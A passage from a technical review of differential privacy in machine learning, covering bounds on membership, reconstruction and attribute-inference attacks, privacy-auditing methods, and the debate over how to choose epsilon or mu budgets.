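It covers reconstruction and attribute inference, where the baseline is the success rate of the best guess without the model. It also covers *singling out*, in which the attacker tries to write a description that fits the unknown record and none of the known ones. The baseline there is the chance that a description written without the model would fit the record. European data protection law uses singling out as a criterion for whether data is anonymous.

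The proof starts from the trade-off curve f, which limits how much any one record's presence can raise an attack's success rate. Because 1 − f is concave, the average success rate over all possible records can't exceed the limit at the average success rate without the record. The average rate without the record is at most the baseline. For DP-SGD, the simulation by Hayes and colleagues approaches the same answer as the number of draws grows. Kulynych and colleagues instead compute the curve with a numerical accountant, so their result is a proven limit rather than an estimate.

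In the running example, a baseline success rate of 10%, such as that of someone guessing which of ten equally common conditions a record mentions, can rise to at most 15.5%. A baseline of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 2.8 in 10,000. These limits apply to a single record. If a patient has five records, one per visit, that all mention the condition, μ for the patient is 1.34, and the 10% baseline can rise to as much as 52%.

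When the right baseline is unknown, a useful summary is the largest possible increase over all baselines, which equals the δ that the algorithm satisfies at ε = 0. For the running example this is 0.107, so none of these attacks can gain more than 10.7 percentage points from the model. The largest gain occurs when the baseline is about 45%.

The state-level data from the 2020 US census satisfy ε = 10.6 at δ = 1e-10. Kulynych and colleagues put the largest possible gain for these data at 52 percentage points, compared with 73 using the method of Balle and colleagues and more than 99 using the (ε, δ) pair alone. A gain of 52 points is still large, but a limit at that level leaves considerable protection.

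Kulynych and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no lower limit holds in general. A simple example supports the conjecture. Two equally likely candidates have gradients of length C that point in opposite directions. With full batches, the attacker must distinguish two bell curves that are 2μ apart, and succeeds with probability Φ(μ). This equals the limit for a baseline of one half, which is 60.6% in the running example. It is higher than the 55.3% limit on membership guesses because the two gradients are twice as far from each other as either is from zero, which is what an absent record contributes.

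In other cases a lower limit is possible. Kulynych and colleagues give one for attributes with two values that aren't equally common, such as whether a patient has a rare disease.

### How wrong the reconstruction must be

A bound on the attacker's success rate suits data such as a number plate, where a guess is either right or wrong. Even a blurred reconstruction of a photo may do harm, so a lower bound on the reconstruction error can be more useful for photos.

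In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) use only the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and the number of steps to calculate an upper limit on how much information training can reveal about a record. By their formula, training in the running example reveals at most about 0.05 bits about a record on average. If an attacker used the model to estimate one normally distributed number in the record, such as a blood test result that the other records don't help to predict, the average squared error would be at least 93% of what it would be without the model.

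For images, they divide the attacker's typical error by that of someone who always guesses the average image. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't help the attacker. They prove lower limits of 0.68 to 0.75 on this ratio for four image datasets at ε = 8. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the limit is still 0.51 at ε = 16, where test accuracy was only one percentage point lower than without differential privacy. The attacks they tried had larger errors than these limits require, and they trace much of the gap to a loose step in their proof. The limits are averages over many records, so an attacker may reconstruct a particular photo more accurately.

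*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) proves that if a record has d numbers that vary independently, no attack can reconstruct it accurately while the privacy budget ρ is much smaller than d. The paper also gives an attack on private linear regression that succeeds once ρ is much larger than d. In tests on photos of elephants and pandas at different resolutions, the attack's error depended on the ratio ρ/d, as the theory predicts.

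ε = 8 at δ = 1e-5 corresponds to a ρ of about 1, while a 64 by 64 pixel colour photo has 12,288 values. But many of those values are nearly redundant, because neighbouring pixels look alike. If the photos vary in only s independent ways and the attacker knows which, reconstruction becomes possible at a ρ of around s. Comparing ρ with the number of values can therefore make a budget look much safer than it is. The successful attack applies only to linear regression, and nobody has shown that the same threshold holds for neural networks trained with DP-SGD.

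### When the baseline is too low

All the limits on success start from a baseline, and a developer who sets it too low will underestimate the risk. The table shows how much this can matter for the number plate. It gives the highest success rate for an attacker who already knows some of the four digits, using μ = 0.268 for ε = 1 and μ = 1.67 for ε = 8, both at δ = 1e-5.

| Digits already known | Baseline | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
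|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.028% | 2.0% |
| Two | 1% | 2.0% | 26% |
| Three | 10% | 15.5% | 65% |

A developer who trains at ε = 8 and assumes that the attacker knows nothing could report a risk of 2%, while an attacker who has seen three of the digits could succeed 65% of the time. Prior knowledge also matters at ε = 1, but there the attacker already had most of the 15.5% chance of success before training.

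The definition of success can have the same effect. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues counted a reconstructed CIFAR-10 image as correct only if every pixel value differed from the true value by at most an eighth of the full range. For an attacker who considers all pixel values equally likely, the baseline is about 1 in 10^1850. Yet images in which only 60% of the values met that standard already looked much like the originals, so a strict definition can count a reconstruction as a failure even when it violates someone's privacy. The baseline is also unrealistically low, because a real attacker would know that photos don't look like random noise.

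A high baseline can also mislead. Kulynych and colleagues consider a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people, and report that the state-level census data could raise an attacker's success at inferring disease status by less than 0.001 percentage points. Someone who guesses that nobody has the disease is already right 99.99% of the time, so even a release that exposed every patient could raise this success rate by only 0.01 percentage points. For a rare condition, the share of patients an attacker can identify at a given false positive rate is more informative than the overall success rate.

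Choosing a realistic baseline is difficult for photos and text, because it requires knowing how predictable they are to someone else. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose a low baseline to make its release look safer, and they ask organisations to justify their choice openly. For high-risk releases, such as models that anyone can download, they recommend using the largest gain across all baselines. That gain is 10.7 percentage points for the running example and about 60 percentage points for a similar run at ε = 8.

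## What attacks and audits recover from privately trained models

If the code is correct, an accountant's ε is an upper limit on the privacy loss, and the real loss could be much smaller. A privacy audit estimates a lower limit by measuring how well an attack succeeds. If the measured ε is higher than the reported one, the guarantee is false, as it was for many runs with shuffled data. If it is much lower, either the training is more private than anyone has proved or the attack was weak.

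### From guesses to a lower bound

A basic audit works as follows:

1. Choose a dataset and a *canary*, a record that should be easy to detect, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Train many networks with the canary and many without it.
3. For each network, guess whether the canary was in the training data. The usual method is to guess "yes" if the network's error on the canary is below some threshold.
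4. Count the true and false positives, and use confidence intervals to allow for luck.
5. Calculate the smallest ε that permits these rates.

The last step rearranges the limit on true positives from the definition of differential privacy:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The auditor uses the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. (A second version of the formula swaps the roles of members and non-members.)

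Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4. Their simplest attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, a ratio of 8.5, which suggests an ε of at least 2.1. But in 1,000 trials of each kind, those rates amount to only 17 true positives and 2 false positives. The 95% confidence intervals allow a true positive rate as low as 0.99% and a false positive rate as high as 0.72%, so the audit certifies an ε of only 0.31. With ten times as many trials and the same rates, it would have certified about 1.5. Even if the attack had made no errors in 1,000 trials of each kind, the audit would have certified no more than 5.60.

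A small ε is especially hard to certify. In the running example, μ is 0.268, and the best possible attack guesses membership correctly 55.3% of the time. The table shows what an auditor with this attack could expect to certify at 95% confidence.

| Networks trained each way | ε certified directly | ε certified from the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
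| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited | 0.21 | 1 |

The direct method never certifies an ε above 0.21 because an attacker who is right 55.3% of the time has odds of only 1.24 to 1, and ln 1.24 is 0.21. To certify ε = 1 directly, the auditor would have to choose a much stricter threshold, with about one false positive in 18,000 trials. Measuring a rate that low accurately takes tens of millions of trials.

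The last column uses a shortcut from *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). This Gaussian method finds the μ that matches the measured error rates and converts it to ε. Common outcomes then provide information about rare ones, much as a sample of ordinary heights can be used to estimate how many people are over two metres tall. In one comparison, the direct method needed 100 million observations to get close to the true ε, and the Gaussian method needed 1,000. Larger values of ε are easier to certify. With 1,000 networks trained each way, the ideal attack would certify an ε of about 7 when the true value is 8.

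The shortcut assumes that the training behaves like Gaussian noise. If an auditor applied it to randomised response with ε = 1, where an attacker can be right 73.1% of the time, they would wrongly conclude that ε is above 5.

Other auditors use fewer trials by checking the evidence as it arrives and stopping once it is strong enough. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) does this, but the lower bound rose slowly in a test on DP-SGD with ε = 2.75 and δ = 1e-5.

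### Attackers who see every step

The accountant's calculation assumes that the attacker sees the network after every step and can choose the target's gradient and all the other data. The 2021 audit gave its strongest attacker all of these powers. This attacker labelled every image with the untrained network's own predictions, which made the ordinary gradients almost zero, and kept them there by setting the learning rate to zero. The noise was then almost the only thing hiding the target's gradient. With a guarantee of ε = 4, the audit measured an ε of 3.6, so better accounting could hardly lower the ε of DP-SGD without further assumptions about the attacker.

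Weaker attackers did much worse. On a dataset of shopping records at ε = 2, an attacker who planted one malicious record and saw every training step achieved 0.25. Changing the planted record at every step raised this to 0.37. Seeing every step was only slightly better than seeing just the final network, so control over gradients mattered more in these experiments.

By 2023, auditors no longer needed an artificial dataset. Nasr and colleagues planted a gradient that was zero except for one entry, which they set to the clipping norm C. The other records' gradients hardly affect any single entry, so the auditor only has to look for the planted value in the noise. Each step provides a new observation, so two training runs are enough. The auditor estimates the privacy loss of one step and uses a privacy accountant to calculate the total.

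The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at δ = 1e-5. The first three columns of measurements come from this audit, and the last comes from a different audit that used a single training run.

| Accountant's ε | Run's own curve, confidence interval | Run's own curve, Bayesian interval | Direct method, confidence interval | One run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| 2 | – | – | – | 1.2 |
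| 4 | 3.40 | 3.73 | 1.37 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 5.80 | 7.09 | 3.63 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 13.95 | 5.25 | – |

The Bayesian figures are closer to the accountant's values, but they depend on an assumption about which error rates were plausible before the audit. Results were similar for images made of random pixels, so ordinary data offers little extra protection from this attacker.

Participants in federated learning can plant gradients, but in most other training people can contribute only records. When the auditors planted images instead and still observed every training step, their estimate of ε came close to the accountant's value, for values below 10, with one type of network but fell well short with a smaller network.

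These audits are also good at finding bugs. The researchers deliberately broke a training program with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, the audit certified that the true ε was above 35. When the program added slightly too little noise, the audit detected the error at a true ε of 1.57, while earlier methods missed it even at 2.17. But because the audit examines individual training steps, it would probably miss an error in how the program selects its batches.

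### One training run

Few developers can afford to train a large network even twice. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) test many canaries in a single run. They flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train the network, and score each canary by how likely it is to have been included. They then guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and can abstain on the rest.

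When δ is zero, each membership guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), even if the guesser knows the results of the earlier coin flips. The number of correct guesses is therefore no higher than the number of heads one would expect from that many independent flips of a coin that lands heads with that maximum probability. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses needs about 755 correct ones to certify at 95% confidence that ε is above 1. A positive δ adds a small correction.

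The CIFAR-10 audit used 5,000 canaries in a training set of 50,000 records, with a chosen gradient planted for each. Accuracy at ε = 8 was 76%, compared with 78% without the audit. The measured ε was 3.5, less than half of the accountant's value. Part of the shortfall is statistical, since even 5,000 correct guesses out of 5,000 would certify an ε of only about 7.4. The method also has to allow for randomised response, which gives an attacker more correct guesses than Gaussian noise does at the same ε.

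The 0.7 measured at ε = 1 is surprisingly high, because with ideal Gaussian noise and 5,000 canaries, an auditor should expect to certify only about 0.4, even with a well-chosen number of guesses. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest result, which may explain some of the 0.7. They acknowledge that this selection lowers the real confidence below 95%.

Later work tries to get more information from one training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes an alternative in which the developer trains on one random canary from each of many small groups, and the auditor guesses which one. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, point out that turning each score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. They instead add up the scores and use the total's approximately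 bell-shaped distribution to get a higher lower bound from the same run. Their method needs access to the training steps.

Canaries can also interfere with each other. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) shows that one run can reveal the true privacy loss only if the auditor can separate the effects of individual records. *UniAud* (2025) finds that one-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easy to detect but interfere less with each other.

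*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits already released models without any new training. It compares known members of the training set with known non-members. Because records weren't assigned to these groups at random, the groups may differ in ways other than membership (for example, the non-members may be newer), and the method has to correct for this. The paper compares this kind of audit to an observational study, and an audit with random assignment to a randomised trial.

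### Only the final network

Nasr and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees only the final weights by training 1,000 networks with a planted image and 1,000 without it, all at ε = 8. On CIFAR-10 they measured an ε of about 1.6. Other combinations of data and network gave much lower values, and random images gave no meaningful bound. The networks that leaked less were also less accurate. The CIFAR-10 network that gave 1.6 was more than 70% accurate, while two of the others were below 50%.

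The attack could detect leaks in models trained with clipped gradients but no noise. For those models, the same kind of audit measured an ε between 23 and 41, depending on C, out of a maximum measurable value of 44. So the noise greatly weakened this attack, although a different attack might have done better.

Better attacks followed within about a year. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, two audits of the final network came within about 30% of the accountant's ε. In one, Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro planted an image and also chose starting weights that made its effect easier to detect. The other, *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), planted chosen gradients. When every step included a planted gradient, hiding the earlier networks gave no extra protection. When only some steps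 did, the final network seemed to leak less than the full sequence of networks.

### Can hiding the earlier steps help?

For some kinds of training, researchers have proved that the final network reveals much less about the training data than the full sequence of networks produced during training, because later steps can reduce the influence of earlier ones.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and each step pulls it 1% of the way back towards a fixed point before adding the new gradient and noise. Take the full-batch version of the running example, with 10,000 steps and σ = 373, and suppose the target's gradient always has length C and the same sign. For an attacker who sees every step, μ = 0.268, or ε = 1. An attacker who sees only the final value learns less, because most of the target's influence from early steps has faded and later noise hides what is left. The final value reveals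 only as much as publishing 199 separate steps would, which gives μ = 0.038, or an ε of about 0.12. Training for longer would not raise this ε.

Jiayuan Ye and Reza Shokri, and separately Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar, proved results of this kind in 2022. They assume a *convex* (bowl-shaped) loss and other conditions, such as smoothness or a limit on how far the parameters can move. If the steps are small enough, training on a smooth convex loss doesn't push two slightly different models further apart. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so a small difference early in training can grow, and the proofs don't apply.

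Without the 1% pull, the example gives no extra protection. The target's gradients add up to 10,000C, the noise has a standard deviation of 37,300C, and μ is again 0.268. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss function for which the final model leaks as much as all the steps together. Nobody would train a useful network with this function, but its existence rules out a better guarantee that covers every loss function. A theorem for ordinary deep networks would have to use some property that this function lacks, and no one has yet found such a property that gives a useful guarantee.

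### Reconstructing medical images at enormous budgets

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, tested how easily someone could recover a patient's image, which membership audits don't measure. They used three datasets: RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images; HAM10000, with 10,015 images of skin lesions; and a set of liver scans in which the network marks the liver and any tumours.

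The researchers compared three attackers. The worst-case attacker knows the data and only has to match the training signal to the right record. A slightly weaker attacker doesn't know the target record but has a perfect reconstruction method, and only has to decide whether the method's output is real. They calculated upper limits on success for these two. For the third attacker, which they call realistic, they ran an actual attack without access to the data.

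This third attacker is a dishonest server in federated learning. The server adds two simple layers to the front of the network and sets the batch size to one. Without noise, it can then recover the input image exactly by dividing the gradient of the first layer's weights by the gradient of its bias. A reconstruction counted as successful if it scored above 80% on a standard measure of image similarity.

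The table shows the results for skin lesions at δ = 8e-7. The accuracy measure is a correlation between predictions and correct answers, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| ε | Accuracy measure | Worst-case limit on reconstruction | Images the server reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 52.0% | 100% | 0% |
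| No privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% |

At an ε of a billion, models were about as accurate as those trained without privacy, yet the server recovered nothing. On RadImageNet, the attack also failed at an ε of a trillion, where the accuracy measure was 70.8%, compared with 71.8% without privacy and 65.0% at ε = 1. A large budget helped even more on the liver scans. The network could hardly mark tumours at ε = 20, where its overlap score was 5.6%, but it scored 29.7% at a billion, about the same as without privacy. The attack on these scans started to work again at an ε of 10^15, where the server recovered 39% of the images with an error below 10%.

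Even at an ε of a billion, the noise still hinders an attacker who has to recover every pixel. On RadImageNet, an ε of a trillion corresponded to σ = 0.054. Suppose the first layer has 500,000 weights. A gradient of length C spread evenly over them has entries of about 0.0014C, while the noise in each entry is 0.054C, nearly 40 times as large. An attacker who already has a copy of the scan can look along the direction of its whole gradient, where the signal is C, about 19 times the noise. A single step is then enough to confirm that the scan was in the data.

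The calculation also suggests two ways to improve the attack, which uses one noisy gradient at a time and keeps the best result. A server that kept the weights fixed and averaged the gradients from 50 passes would reduce the noise about sevenfold. A model of what scans normally look like could remove more of it. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the upper limits. They warn against treating their results as permission to use any privacy budget, and recommend huge budgets mainly to people who would otherwise train without differential privacy.

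Their guarantees are also per image. Some patients contributed several images to RadImageNet, and the researchers couldn't tell which images belonged to the same person.

### What a failed attack shows

Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a low measured ε could mean either that DP-SGD protects people much better than anyone can prove or that the attack was weak. The first interpretation has long appealed to developers because it would let them use large values of ε without losing much accuracy. Some researchers have trained language models at ε = 100,000 and argued that they might be safe in practice.

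The medical results and VaultGemma's failure to reproduce its training text are good evidence that large privacy budgets stop some known attacks. Both concern attackers who don't have a copy of the record, which is the situation most patients would worry about. For records that are hard enough to guess, the proven limits on reconstruction support the same conclusion at moderately large ε, but not at ε = 1 billion, where the limit for these scans was 100%.

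The history of audits is the best evidence for the second interpretation. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the 2021 audit measured an ε below 1 with the ordinary training data, even though its attacker saw every training step and could plant gradients. The 2023 audit measured up to 7.09 with similar access. DP-SGD had not become less private in between, so the 2021 measurement was low mostly because the audit was weak. The 2021 paper predicted that the gap between measured and guaranteed ε would probably never close completely for attackers who can plant only a training example. By 2023 it had almost closed for such attackers on one type of network at ε below 10, if they saw every step.

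Many of the strongest results rely on planted gradients or specially chosen starting weights. They show that a developer can't assume in general that the true ε is smaller than the proven bound, but not that someone with only the final weights can detect an ordinary patient's record.

A defence that targets the audit can also produce a low measured ε. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* adds a filter that scores each training example using the privately trained network and drops the most unusual ones. The proven ε stays the same and accuracy hardly changes, but the measured ε falls to nearly zero in many tests with planted images, called canaries. The filter may make training more private, or it may only remove the odd images that auditors tend to plant, in which case a normal-looking canary could reveal the leak again. Measured leakage was still lower with the filter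 than without it, even for canaries designed to evade it. The paper nevertheless calls the measured ε a "moving target", because each new attack can raise it.

The disagreement matters more at larger budgets. At ε = 1, the proof alone keeps membership guesses in the running example close to chance. At ε = 8, the measured ε of 1.6 would correspond to about 58% accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the accountant's value allows 80%. At an ε of a billion, the proof gives patients almost no protection, so their privacy depends on nobody finding a better attack on a model that may already be public.

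## How people choose a budget, and whether epsilon is the problem

No theorem says how much privacy loss is acceptable, so somebody has to decide. Most developers follow a convention, which Ponomareva and colleagues set out as three tiers:

- An ε of at most 1 gives strong protection.
- An ε of at most 10 gives reasonable protection for many uses.
- An ε above 10 gives weak protection or none. The developer then needs other evidence, such as an audit, before releasing the model.

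They advise developers to aim for the lowest tier they can reach. The tiers apply to an ε that covers everything one person contributed. With five hospital visits per patient, the running example has ε = 1 per visit but about 6.2 per patient, so it falls in the second tier.

### What the tiers rest on

The first tier is based on the calculation that an ε of 1 lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of at most 2.72. Setting the cutoff at exactly 1 is still a judgement, since an agency that won't let the odds more than double needs an ε of 0.69.

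The second tier is based mostly on habit. Ponomareva and colleagues call it a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal", and explain that complex models tend to remain useful at an ε of about 10. At such values, the definition alone guarantees very little privacy.

People also appeal to precedent, but the precedents cover different amounts of a user's data. Facebook used ε = 2 for one day of a user's movements, and Apple used 2 to 16 for one day of a user's data. Microsoft described an ε of 4 for six months of a user's contributions. Google's Spanish keyboard model had an ε of 8.9 for everything on one device. Apple's daily budget could add up to far more than Google's within a week, so these numbers aren't a common standard.

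Another argument for large budgets is that they still protect against some attacks. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a language model at ε = 320 reduced the success of an attack that extracts training text by a factor of 15. As with the medical images, a better attack could extract more.

Finally, they expected better accounting to show that trained models are more private than their ε suggests. Audits have since mostly ruled this out for attackers who see every training step, though not for ordinary attackers who see only the final network.

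A later calculation gives the second tier some support. If the training behaves like Gaussian noise, ε = 10 at δ = 1e-5 corresponds to μ = 2, so nobody can guess membership with more than 84% accuracy. But people were using 10 as a limit before they had this figure, and many would not consider that reasonable protection.

### What the official guidelines recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not set a limit either. Its draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) described ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. The draft called the evidence for larger values less clear, although many organisations had used values up to 20, and listed the choice of ε as an open question.

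According to the draft, δ is also usually set to 1e-5 because this keeps both ε and δ fairly small and a shared value makes guarantees easier to compare. Near and Darais considered the exact choice less important for algorithms that can't publish a record outright, such as those that add Gaussian noise. They advised developers to report the original parameters as well, so that others can recalculate ε at a different δ. So 1e-5 is a convention too, and for datasets with more than 100,000 records it conflicts with the rule that δ should be below 1/N.

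Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) replaced the draft with a final version in March 2025. In NIST's announcement, co-author Gary Howarth said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." The guidelines are meant to help organisations evaluate claims about differential privacy, but each organisation still has to choose that balance itself.

Statistical offices face the same problem. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) argues that the budget should depend on how sensitive the data is, how much the office trusts the users, and what the public thinks. It adds that the field needs more real publications whose budgets come from a rigorous method.

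### Starting from an acceptable risk

A developer can set a limit on what an attacker could do and calculate the noise from that limit, instead of choosing ε first and then working out what it permits. In Pathiraja and Reiter's method, the data holder limits an attacker's odds of learning a sensitive fact, and a formula converts that limit to ε.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, don't use ε. In the simplest version of their method, the developer chooses the largest acceptable *advantage*, which is the attacker's true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An advantage of 0 means the attacker can only guess, and 1 means the attacker is always right. A program then searches for the smallest σ that meets this limit, calculating the trade-off curve for each value it tries. The search takes about a minute for 10,000 training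 steps.

Suppose the developer in the running example accepts an advantage of 0.15, which means that an attacker can be right at most 57.5% of the time when members and non-members are equally common. The usual method is to find the ε that guarantees this for every possible algorithm, which is 0.30. Reaching it at δ = 1e-5 takes a σ of about 11, but with that much noise the attacker's real advantage is only about 0.04. Calculating from the trade-off curve shows that a σ of about 2.7 is enough, which corresponds to ε = 1.47.

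The developer gets a more accurate model by giving up protection that the target didn't require. This is reasonable if the target describes what people need, but two algorithms with the same advantage can differ greatly in how many members an attacker can identify with very few false accusations. Kulynych and colleagues show that for some algorithms, switching to an advantage target of 0.5 could raise the attacker's true positive rate by about 30 percentage points at a false positive rate of 10%. The increase is smaller for Gaussian noise.

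They therefore recommend limiting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The table compares both kinds of target in the running example.

| Target | σ if calculated through one (ε, δ) pair | σ if calculated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of at most 0.15 | about 11 | about 2.7 |
| At most 2% of members identified at a false positive rate of 1% | about 5.3 | about 3.7 |

The second target requires almost exactly the σ of 3.8 that gives ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5. A developer could therefore justify the running example without mentioning ε, by saying that an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of non-members as members should correctly identify no more than about 2% of members.

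Kulynych and colleagues don't explain why 2% is acceptable, but say that guidance on such targets should take account of the law. Microsoft's *DP-SGD Calculator*, an online tool that also starts from membership risk, uses colours to suggest how to read its results, but Microsoft tells users to decide for themselves what is acceptable. The calculator relies on an approximation that can be off by up to 0.015. This matters little for a large risk, but it is about a seventh of the running example's advantage of 0.107.

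### What this does for accuracy

In their 2025 follow-up on reconstruction and attribute inference, Kulynych and colleagues tested how much accuracy a developer can gain. They trained GPT-2 with differential privacy to classify short texts as positive or negative in opinion. The developer's requirement was that the model could raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 15 percentage points, whatever that chance was beforehand.

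An earlier analysis based on Rényi differential privacy required so much noise to meet this target that the model was only 52% accurate, barely better than a coin flip. Using the trade-off curve reduced the required noise by about 20% and raised accuracy to 70%. The training method was the same, so the gain came entirely from calculating the risk more precisely.

A gain of 18 points from 20% less noise is unusually large. It probably reflects a task where the model goes from learning almost nothing to learning something over a narrow range of noise levels. The gain is also measured against an older analysis, so a developer who already calculates the risk from the trade-off curve gains nothing further. Someone who keeps ε = 1 will use the same noise as before.

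### Recommended values of μ

People who report μ instead of ε need new conventions, because few have a sense of whether μ = 0.5 is large. Bogdan Kulynych and Antti Honkela proposed some in June 2026, in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*. They start from an algorithm that satisfies ε with δ = 0 and look for the μ that allows an attacker the same success. The answer depends on how one measures success, so they use three measures. For ε = 1, they give these results:

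| Measure of risk | Moderately rare events | Very rare events |
|---|---|---|
| True positives divided by false positives | μ = 0.40 (false positive rate of 1%) | μ = 0.23 (rate of 0.001%) |
| Share of accusations that are correct | μ = 0.35 (1% of members found) | μ = 0.22 (0.001% found) |
| The usual (ε, δ) conversion | μ = 0.27 (δ = 1e-5) | μ = 0.20 (δ = 1e-8) |

The last row uses the exact formula for Gaussian noise. In every row, μ must be smaller if rare events matter, because output with Gaussian noise occasionally reveals much more than usual. Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and μ = ε/3 where rare events can be ignored.

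Applied to ε = 1, the two rules fall on either side of the running example:

| Choice | μ | σ needed | ε at δ = 1e-5 | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/5 | 0.20 | about 5.1 | 0.73 | 54.0% |
| The pair (1, 1e-5) | 0.27 | about 3.8 | 1 | 55.3% |
| ε/3 | 0.33 | about 3.1 | 1.27 | 56.6% |

The three choices hardly differ in accuracy, but they differ more for an attacker who makes very few accusations. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, the true positive rate cannot exceed 2.72 times the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the ratio can reach 2.4 for μ = 0.20, 3.2 for μ = 0.27 and 4.2 for μ = 0.33. The cautious rule, μ = 0.20, keeps the ratio within the 2.72 limit down to a false positive rate of about one in a million.

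For a hospital, where a single confident accusation could do serious harm, μ = ε/5 is the better rule. It requires about a third more noise than the pair (1, 1e-5). However, both rules start from the existing advice about ε, so if an ε of 10 is too large, the μ of 2 that the cautious rule derives from it is also too large.

### The case against large epsilons

Some critics argue that ε has no agreed meaning and that large values give people only nominal protection. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) illustrates this with randomised response, in which a person answering a yes-or-no question at ε = 14 would give a false answer less than once in a million times. The review reports that one of the inventors of differential privacy called such values pointless, and that Dwork recommended an ε of at most 1. Apple had used values between 6 and 43. Ponomareva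 and colleagues, who defend values up to 10, also repeat the critics' phrase "DP in the name only" when discussing their third tier.

The critics' randomised response example makes ε = 14 look worse than it is for a neural network. In their survey, an attacker can be almost certain about everyone. Gaussian noise with the same ε at δ = 1e-5 has a μ of about 2.6, which limits membership guesses to about 90% accuracy. That is still poor protection, so the critics' conclusion holds at ε = 14. It is less clear-cut at ε = 8, where the limit is 80%.

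In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) found that the private models they tested were either too inaccurate to be useful or had privacy guarantees too weak to be meaningful. Pretraining has since made this untrue for easy tasks such as CIFAR-10, but it is still a fair description of harder ones, such as training an ImageNet classifier from scratch.

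A panel of experts also supports the criticism. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked 13 privacy researchers to rate statements about synthetic data, which are artificial datasets that imitate real ones. After three anonymous rounds, the panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero, and that developers should test differentially private synthetic data with the same attacks as other synthetic data. The panel was small, and its members came largely from one research community. Two of them, Josep Domingo-Ferrer and Krishnamurty Muralidhar, had also co-written the 2022 review, so the panel's judgement is not fully independent of that review.

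The panel was right that a reader learns little from a single large ε, but reporting the trade-off curve is a better remedy than running attacks, which can miss leaks.

*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) points out that ε covers every person who could be in any dataset, so a hospital can't use it to determine how exposed its actual patients are. This limitation follows from making a guarantee that holds without assumptions about the data. A calculation for the actual patients would be more informative, but it would not apply to the next dataset.

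### Cyffers's defence

Cyffers argues that the difficulty of choosing ε has become an excuse for avoiding differential privacy. She thinks this difficulty comes from privacy itself, and that any serious method would face it.

Her first argument is that people are bad at judging privacy risks. People once thought removing names from records was enough to protect privacy, but Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of people in the 1990 US census. People also misjudge probabilities, for instance failing to see that 1 in 10 is the same as 10 in 100. Whether a disclosure does harm also depends on who receives it and why, which no single number can capture.

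All of this is true, but part of the difficulty comes from reporting a single (ε, δ) pair, which developers can avoid by reporting μ. Cyffers would let researchers use μ internally but convert it to ε for publication, since only the rough size of ε matters. But the conversion formula she quotes, μ√(2 ln(1/δ)), can err in either direction. For the running example it gives 1.29 instead of 1. For μ = 2 it gives 9.6 instead of 10, which overstates the protection.

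Her second argument is that the alternatives lack composition and post-processing. *K-anonymity*, for example, makes each person in a published table indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, but an attacker who combines two such tables from the same data may still identify someone. Other methods compare synthetic records with real ones and treat a lack of close matches as evidence of privacy. Pilgram and colleagues' panel also rejected these similarity measures when used alone, so Cyffers and the critics agree on this point.

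This is a good argument for differential privacy, and probably the best one in the paper. But it doesn't favour ε over μ, since guarantees stated in μ have both properties too. It also doesn't show that a very large ε is useful, because a guarantee can compose correctly and still be too weak to protect anyone.

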